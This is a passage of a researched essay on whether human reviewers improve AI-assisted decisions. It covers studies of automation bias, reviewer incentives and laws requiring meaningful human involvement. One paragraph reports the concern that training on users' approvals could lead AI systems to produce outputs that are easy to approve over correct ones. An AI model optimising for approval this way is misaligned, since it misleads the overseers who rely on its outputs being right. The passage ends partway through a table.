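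Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, object that the earlier experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical participant worked through 30 cases in one session without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (+0.3), but that estimate comes from 24 results and is compatible with no gain. Nobody had varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. The benefits official seldom learns whether a refusal was right, so for now the negative estimate probably describes her situation better.

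Medical studies had similar results. Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies in 2025 and found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that AI generally improved the doctors' performance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026) that doctors with a language model did not always beat the model alone, though they call the evidence highly uncertain.

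*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, is more positive, since most of the studies reported benefits from teamwork. But they usually measured short-term task performance, not patient outcomes. The general pattern also has clear exceptions. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care. An estimated 85 percent of the AI drafts that doctors had revised scored 4 or more, compared with 65 percent of explanations by doctors alone and 53 percent by AI alone. This was a writing task, the kind for which Vaccaro and colleagues had found signs of a gain.

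### Accepting wrong outputs

A reviewer with automation bias has a low *d*, because she accepts errors that she could have caught. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in 20 percent of cases and the most experienced in 46 percent.

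Doctors can also fail to notice that a system is wrong even as the evidence builds up. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The doctors saw each result immediately.

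Participants gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect: 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they got it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

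Following the labels also deprived the doctors of evidence. In the first experiment, a typical doctor left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug. Similarly, a benefits official who accepts nearly every refusal the system proposes rarely finds out what would have happened if she had paid.

The experiments may exaggerate the danger. The doctors knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody had warned them that the system might be faulty. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable at first. The doctors' final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results, are harder to defend.

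### Rejecting right ones

Reviewers who distrust a good system have a high *f*. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents. Some of the accounts contained lies. Each came with a verdict that participants believed was from an AI lie detector. The researchers had invented the verdicts, which were right 89 percent of the time for some participants and 54 percent for others.

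The more accurate detector's verdicts had an AUC of 0.90, the chance that a randomly chosen truthful account is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. People who saw these verdicts scored 0.76 in their own judgments. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the verdicts scored 0.54, but the difference was not significant.

Participants were much more willing to reject an accusation than a verdict of honesty. On a 100-point scale, they moved the better detector's ratings 17 points towards truth when it accused someone of lying, but only 3 points towards lying when it judged someone honest. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and that accusing someone has negative social consequences. In a fraud office, the same reluctance to accuse would protect some innocent applicants as well as some guilty ones.

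People also departed further from the most confident verdicts. This is partly to be expected, because anyone who hedges will end up further from a verdict at the end of the scale than from one near the middle. The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so high-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones.

Radiologists sometimes also give good advice too little weight. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI did better than 78 percent of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports this from a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team calls the problem automation neglect.

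Alex Moehring, an economist who worked on the study, says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's opinion as new evidence, although it often came from the same features of the image that they had already considered. Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 70 percent chance of disease, and the AI, responding to the same shadow, also estimates 70 percent. The combined estimate should stay near 70 percent because both are based on the same shadow. If they were based on independent evidence, it would rise to about 84 percent.

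### Judges, bankers and recruiters

Laboratory participants have little at stake, so evidence from real decisions is valuable. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this partly by relying on the random assignment of cases to judges, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions.

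"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90 percent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that wanted to keep only the useful overrides would have to track each judge's results over many cases, because a judge's confidence may be a poor indicator of whether an override is right.

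*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial run with Kosuke Imai, a statistician at Harvard. *Man and machine* describes it as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The judge saw a risk assessment and its recommendation in some cases but not in others. The recommendations did not make decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. The team's analysis also suggests that automatically following the risk assessment would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The other city's results therefore don't show that algorithms should replace judges everywhere, because the quality of the particular tool matters as much as the quality of the judge.

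Lawmakers also expect reviewers to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, using about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair and others from a generic one that discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the reviewers did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that reviewers followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased.

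The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, concludes that oversight alone is not enough and may perpetuate discrimination. This is to be expected when reviewers see one application at a time.

### Skill that fades

Even a reviewer who starts out well may get worse, because skills fade without use. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations, and looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised,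 so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice for the moments when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to people who supervise AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They add that AI companies may train their systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward outputs that are easy to approve rather than correct.

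### What diligence costs

Some reviewers could catch more errors but have little reason to try. Suppose it costs the official *c* in time and effort to check a file properly, errors occur at rate *p*, and she finds every error she looks for. If the agency pays her a reward *R* for each error she catches, checking a file earns her *p* × *R* on average. She gains from checking only if

*R* > *c* / *p*

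If checking a file costs a reviewer the equivalent of $4 and one file in 20 contains an error, the reward for finding an error must exceed $80 to make checking worthwhile. If the developers improve the system until only one file in 1,000 contains an error, the reward must exceed $4,000, or about $6,700 if she finds only 60 percent of the errors.

The agency's average spending on rewards need not rise, since paying $4,000 once in 1,000 files comes to $4 a file. But the agency pays more for each error caught. Someone also has to confirm that it was an error, or the reviewer could earn money by overriding correct outputs.

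Paying for correct final decisions is far more expensive, because the official is paid for nearly every file even if she approves them all unread. Checking raises her chance of being paid only by *p*, so the payment for each correct file must exceed *c*/*p*. With one error in 1,000, that is more than $4,000 on almost every file. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, the amount needed to keep reviewers making an effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

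Their proof extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm may get the best results from a person and a machine working together but find it too expensive to keep the person diligent. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes three alternatives: delaying adoption of the AI, running it without review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people attentive.

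Professional pride and fear of blame also motivate reviewers, but the model includes them only if they count as part of the reward. Still, some evidence supports the model's central prediction. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés. Recruiters who got advice from a better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than recruiters who got advice from a worse one.

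Overriding an AI tool can also mean more work and legal risk for a reviewer than agreeing with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is harmless when an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she overrides the tool, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. If she agrees and orders a needless biopsy, it may harm the patient but is easier for her to justify.

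Greater public scrutiny doesn't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. They seem to have been trying to avoid criticism more than to make better decisions.

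Yin and colleagues propose that the agency plant errors in the system's output for a known share of files and pay the official a bonus for each one she corrects. If 2 percent of files contain a planted error, the bonus needs to exceed only $200, however rarely the system itself goes wrong. Airport screening software already adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The planted errors must look like real ones, and the agency must make sure none reaches an applicant. If the system's own error rate is one in 1,000, the official will also see about 20 planted errors for every real one.

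### The dispute over doctors

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, limits the claim to five tasks: questioning patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment by the guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Where AI is consistently better at these tasks, they argue, a doctor who supervises it to correct its errors will probably make the care worse. They expect such systems to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

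Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company that uses AI in medical care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, as Medical Economics notes.

Their case rests partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that when AI outperformed people, adding people made the results worse, and partly on medical comparisons. In one, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 16 percent of the 302 they reviewed. In a trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care. Their case also draws on chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers alone but no longer do. But a chess game produces a result within hours, while a doctor may wait years to find out whether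 a treatment worked.

The American Medical Association defended the doctor's role with a new framework for AI. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The association represents doctors, so it too has an interest in the outcome. Whyte's reply is a reasonable account of what patients want, but he does not address the claim that doctors make diagnoses worse when they correct a system that is better at diagnosis than they are.

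The physician Sumant Ranji makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He writes that hospitals have learned over decades that improving a measurable step in care does not always improve patients' health. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Emanuel and his co-authors could answer that this trial tested clinicians with AI, the arrangement they criticise. But the trial shows that good scores on diagnosis and planning may not lead to better health, and much of the evidence Emanuel and his co-authors use consists of such scores, often from simulated patients.

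The essay also claims more than the meta-analysis supports. Vaccaro and colleagues mostly studied people who made the final choice in every case. A doctor who lets the AI decide and steps in only when something looks dangerous may worsen far fewer decisions.

### Rare and severe errors

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, but agencies often appoint reviewers to stop the few that would do serious harm. The official who fixes 3 decisions and spoils 4.75 lowers accuracy, but she still does more good than harm if the errors she fixes are, on average, more than 1.6 times as bad as those she introduces. That could easily be true if she keeps families from losing their rent money and her own mistakes are small overpayments.

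She may also be useful when the system fails. Suppose a broken data feed makes half of its outputs wrong for a day. With the same *d* and *f*, she corrects 30 decisions per hundred and makes 2.5 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 27.5. On an ordinary day, she causes a net loss of 1.75. On accuracy alone, she would be worth having only if at least about one day in 17 were that bad. But if she noticed the fault and had the authority to stop the system, she could prevent much more harm than by correcting files one at a time.

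However, people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested people on an artificial version of baggage screening. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A severe error that occurs once in 10,000 files is even rarer. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined provide little evidence about such errors, because with 30 cases per participant, it would take about 333 participants to encounter one on average.

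The agency could tell the official to override the output only when the file clearly contradicts it or a mistake would do great harm. Suppose she then catches just 20 percent of errors but wrongly changes only 0.5 percent of correct outputs. In every 100 decisions, she corrects one error and introduces about half of one, so accuracy rises slightly, to 95.5 percent. She catches fewer errors than she would in a broader role but does more good overall, provided she can recognise the severe ones.

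### Designs that support reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues collect ways of helping reviewers from research on automation and interface design, and argue for them without testing them together. One method is to have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the machine's. This should reduce automation bias, because she can't adopt an answer she hasn't seen. But it takes about as long as doing the work without the system, and the benefits official would have little to compare with a score based on 300 variables. Liu and colleagues' clinical review adds another reason for caution, because doctors did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the decision simply passed from one to the other.

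The agency could also protect officials' attention and skill by limiting how long they review without a break, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly decide some files without the system. Deciding files unaided takes time, but it also gives the agency independent decisions to compare with the system's. Reviewers should not be people who benefit when an output is approved, such as a manager whose bonus depends on the number of files closed.

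The agency could also divide the work, so that the system decides some parts and the official decides the others. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried a fixed division, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The larger 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI had separate parts, but the studies also differed in other ways. Rajpurkar suggests that AI should read the X-rays it is confident about and doctors should read the rest. This requires a system whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, sorting questions by confidence raised accuracy by less than half a point.

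Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a second human check on consequential actions, which the benefits agency could apply to overrides. Of the official's 7.75 overrides per hundred files, only 3 are right. If a colleague read those files and confirmed 80 percent of the right overrides but blocked 70 percent of the wrong ones, the pair would correct 2.4 decisions and get about 1.4 wrong that had been right. This would raise accuracy to 96 percent, and the colleague would read fewer than eight files in every hundred. The gain depends on her judging independently, since a colleague who trusts the official's overrides would block very few.

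Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether review is working by planting errors and recording how reviewers behave. If a reviewer spends less and less time on each file while her approval rate stays the same, she may have stopped reading. If she misses planted errors, her manager could give her a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the records to judge her performance. A reviewer who knows her manager counts overrides can also produce the expected number of them without reading more carefully.

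## What the law requires of a human decision-maker

Many laws require a person to review what a machine decides. The laws discussed here cover whether she takes a real part in the decision, what her employer gives her to work with, and what she looks at, but none specifies how many of the machine's mistakes she must catch. Some laws limit the decisions that a machine may make alone. Others require companies and agencies to build systems that people can oversee, and to appoint suitable people to oversee them. A few reserve a decision for a particular kind of person, such as a licensed doctor.

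An agency can satisfy one of these rules and break another. If the benefits official reads every file closely, her agency is probably not making solely automated decisions. But if only a doctor may find an applicant fit for work, the official cannot lawfully make that finding, even if she has read the file closely.

### Europe's limit on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone income support has such effects. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need such a law. Germany, for example, allows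 fully automated administrative decisions only where a law permits them and the authority has no discretion.

Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if human oversight of it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. The benefits official has the authority, but she has three minutes for a file that takes twelve to read, so she cannot consider all the data in it.

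Courts have looked closely at what reviewers do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it did not explain what qualifications and knowledge they had.

Later that year the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether a company can make an automated decision by supplying a score to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned a woman down after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

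The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

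By the same reasoning, if the benefits agency bought its scores from an outside company and officials refused nearly everyone above the threshold, the company would probably be making automated decisions itself, even though officials signed the refusals.

The Court did not say what percentage of agreement counts as drawing strongly on a score, and agreement alone is hard to interpret. If the system is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will agree with it 95 times, while one who approves everything unread will agree 100 times. An investigator who sees only these rates would have trouble telling the perfect reviewer from the one who read nothing, so she also needs to know what each reviewer read and how long they took.

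### What the applicant may ask

A person subject to a solely automated decision also has a right under the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved." In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient.

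The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but it could be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

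The official might adequately explain the decision by telling the benefits applicant that the system gave her 71 points, that the threshold was 70, and that she would have scored 62 if she had not moved house in March. The official could not work out the second score mentally, but could change the date in the system and run it again if the agency's software allows this. The ruling does not require the agency to provide such software, since the agency can explain the result in other ways.

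The explanation may still be unsatisfying, because the applicant learns that her move counted against her but not why moving house should matter. Selbst and Barocas call this problem nonintuitiveness. She also loses this particular right if the official's involvement is real enough to take the decision outside Article 22, even if the official made the decision because of the score.

### Britain's new test

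The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

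The change has a greater effect on what agencies may do without a person. Article 22B keeps tight limits on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity. For most other data, organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, ministers may specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

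A British benefits agency could therefore refuse income support automatically on the basis of payroll records and review only the cases where applicants object. If the file mentions a disability, however, Article 22B applies, and the agency needs explicit consent or a legal basis that meets stricter conditions. British law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 1998, provided an officer is responsible for their operation.

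In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. It said a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department, was writing in a personal capacity.

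The official would find the committee's standard harder to meet than the one in the 2018 guidelines. The score is already on the screen when she opens each file, so even if she reads every page, she cannot be sure she would have reached the same view without the score. The committee's recommendations, which include an AI bill and prior approval for high-risk systems, are not law. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

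### American rules on influence

California also uses human involvement to decide which systems its rules cover. From 1 January 2027, its privacy regulations apply to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that to count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover only businesses above certain thresholds, including about $28 million in annual revenue, and do not list public benefits among the areas covered. Under the same test, the benefits official would count as involved if she understood what a score of 71 implies and had time to read the file, even if she did not know how the system arrived at 71.

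Colorado assumes the opposite. Its new law, also due to take effect on 1 January, applies when a system "materially influences" a decision in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and government benefits, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. In November 2026 the state's attorney general adopted rules that presume a system has this influence whenever it produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision.

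*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes an example from the rules in which a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The rules still presume that the score influenced her, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply hires the person at the top of the list.

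An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently analysed substantial information other than the score and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. A decision that went against the score also helps. This list resembles the second of two versions on which the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The first version included, as an example of evidence, a record of the decision-maker's own judgment made before she could see the output.

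The radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment examined every image themselves and had the expertise to classify it, yet a wrong suggestion led many of them to the wrong answer. An employer could have proved that they looked at the images, but not that they reached their answers independently of the suggestion.

If the act binds the benefits agency, an official who spends three minutes on each file would not be doing enough to rebut the presumption. Twenty minutes might be enough if she records what she read. She would not need to understand the score, and the agency's case would be stronger the less she used it, but the system would then save little time.

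The presumption determines only whether the act's duties apply, not whether a refusal is lawful or fair. Once the act applies, the applicant can learn what role the system played and ask for a person to review the refusal, though the statute requires this review only to the extent commercially reasonable. According to Staney, the agency must complete the review within 45 days, and AI may not assist the reviewer. This protects the reviewer from automation bias, but it also prevents the reviewer from rerunning the model to find out whether a wrong date changed the result.

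The text published by the Colorado General Assembly also exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. An assistant that only points the official to pages in the file might qualify, although what it leaves out could influence her as much as a score would.

In early December 2026 the rules were not yet final. A court had also put enforcement of the act on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

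### The AI Act's five abilities

The oversight requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems whether or not a decision is solely automated. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Annex III classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, so the benefits agency would have to comply.

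Under Article 14(4), the system must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, among other things. A short course could teach the official that the system is less reliable for self-employed applicants. Detecting anomalies is harder, because a score of 71 that should have been 40 looks like any other score unless something in the file contradicts it. Her superiors could find such errors more easily in aggregate data, and the Act does not explicitly require one person to have all the abilities listed.

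The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Training can make her aware of it but may not stop her from deferring to the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on the design of the workplace. A provider cannot control how many files the agency gives an official each day. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on current research into the bias and to hold both the provider and the agency accountable.

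Next, she must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available. If the score is a probability, she has to know that 70 percent describes a group of similar applicants, and doesn't mean that this applicant has lied or that the refusal is 70 percent justified. She can learn this without following the calculation. If "interpret" also means knowing which facts produced the score, she may be unable to interpret the output of a neural network with 300 inputs, even with an explanation tool.

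The remaining abilities are about controlling the system. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. She must also be able to intervene or halt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it stops in a safe state. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a benefits system that stops may leave people without money for rent, so the agency needs a fallback, such as deciding urgent applications by hand.

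Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities where this would be disproportionate. People can try to meet this requirement directly, because they can compare the two faces themselves.

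None of this binds the benefits agency yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's first substantive amendment of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

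In December 2026, therefore, Article 14 is law but does not yet apply to systems like the agency's. The regulation's full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that it amends the AI Act and the EU's laws on civil aviation and machinery. It does not amend the GDPR, so Article 22 still protects benefits applicants.

### Decisions reserved for people

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to review requests for treatment. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is necessary. That person must consider what the patient's own doctor recommends, along with the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Arizona passed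 a similar law that requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and use independent medical judgment.

These laws set a higher standard than a ban on solely automated decisions, because the doctor has to make the decision, not just take part in it. She may use software to find relevant pages in the record. California's act sets no minimum time, but a doctor could hardly consider a medical history in the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, a figure the company disputes.

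If the benefits agency had to decide disability claims under such a law, the official could not refuse one on medical grounds. She would have to send the file to a doctor, who would compare the applicant's condition with the legal definition of disability. The doctor would need to be able to decide the claim without the system's score, though she wouldn't need to reproduce it. That is realistic for many back injury claims, but less so when the evidence itself comes from a machine, such as a model that finds early disease in scans that look normal to a radiologist.

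California's new employment law, SB 947, is less demanding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

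SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains why a right to override was not enough. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told US labour officials that Amazon's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. The company said supervisors could override the system. One Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time workers dismissed about 300 for inefficiency in roughly a year. These figures don't show how many dismissals were wrong or how often a supervisor stepped in.

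Corroboration is a useful test because it requires evidence for the particular result. In a benefits case, it would allow a refusal based on payslips showing that the applicant earns more than the limit, but block one based only on her resemblance to people who were ineligible. The test is weaker if the supporting information comes from the same source as the score. A manager who checks a low productivity rating against the scanner log it was based on confirms only that the software copied the log correctly. The state can fine employers up to $500 per violation, but workers cannot sue under the act.

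### Judges and officials who take advice

Some of the law on human decision-makers comes from cases about how a person used a machine's advice. The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge referred to his high-risk COMPAS score, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept secret how it weighs the factors.

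The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the facts behind his score, including his own answers and criminal record. Courts may consider such scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports that contain a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

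The warning calls for caution but doesn't specify how far a judge should discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and received few answers. A judge can also easily supply the required independent reasons after deciding on a sentence. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody could test that.

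Under the same approach, the benefits official could note the score but would have to justify a refusal on other grounds, such as undeclared income. American welfare law is similar for people who already receive benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required agencies to offer a hearing before ending welfare payments. After the hearing, the decision-maker must state her reasons and the evidence she relied on.

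English courts ask whether the official made adequate enquiries. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords reviewed a minister's order that a council carry out a school reorganisation. Lord Diplock wrote that a decision-maker must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information he needs to answer it. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies this duty to councils that use AI. It warns that a council may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from, or how relevant or reliable they are.

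Judges generally let the official decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought her enquiries sufficient. She may rely on advice and does not have to repeat an expert's work. The benefits official should ask whether this applicant qualifies, not whether the score is above 70. If the file mentions a job that ended last week and the system uses last month's payroll data, she should check whether the job has ended. Failing to check would be hard to defend even if the system were right about most applicants.

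Authorities must also enquire about the system itself. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, with an officer checking every match before anyone acted on it. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached its duty to consider equality because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's refusal to disclose its training data did not excuse the force. The officer's check did not satisfy the duty either, and the judges observed that people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

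### Which requirements the gap affects

An agency can meet some of these requirements by spending money. Others are hard for the official to meet because she cannot follow what the system computes, and still others have little to do with computing.

| What the law asks for | Examples | Effect of the computational gap |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Colorado | Little, if the agency hires enough staff |
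| Authority to change or stop the result | GDPR guidelines, AI Act, California | None |
| Training and competence | AI Act, Colorado | Little for general knowledge of the system |
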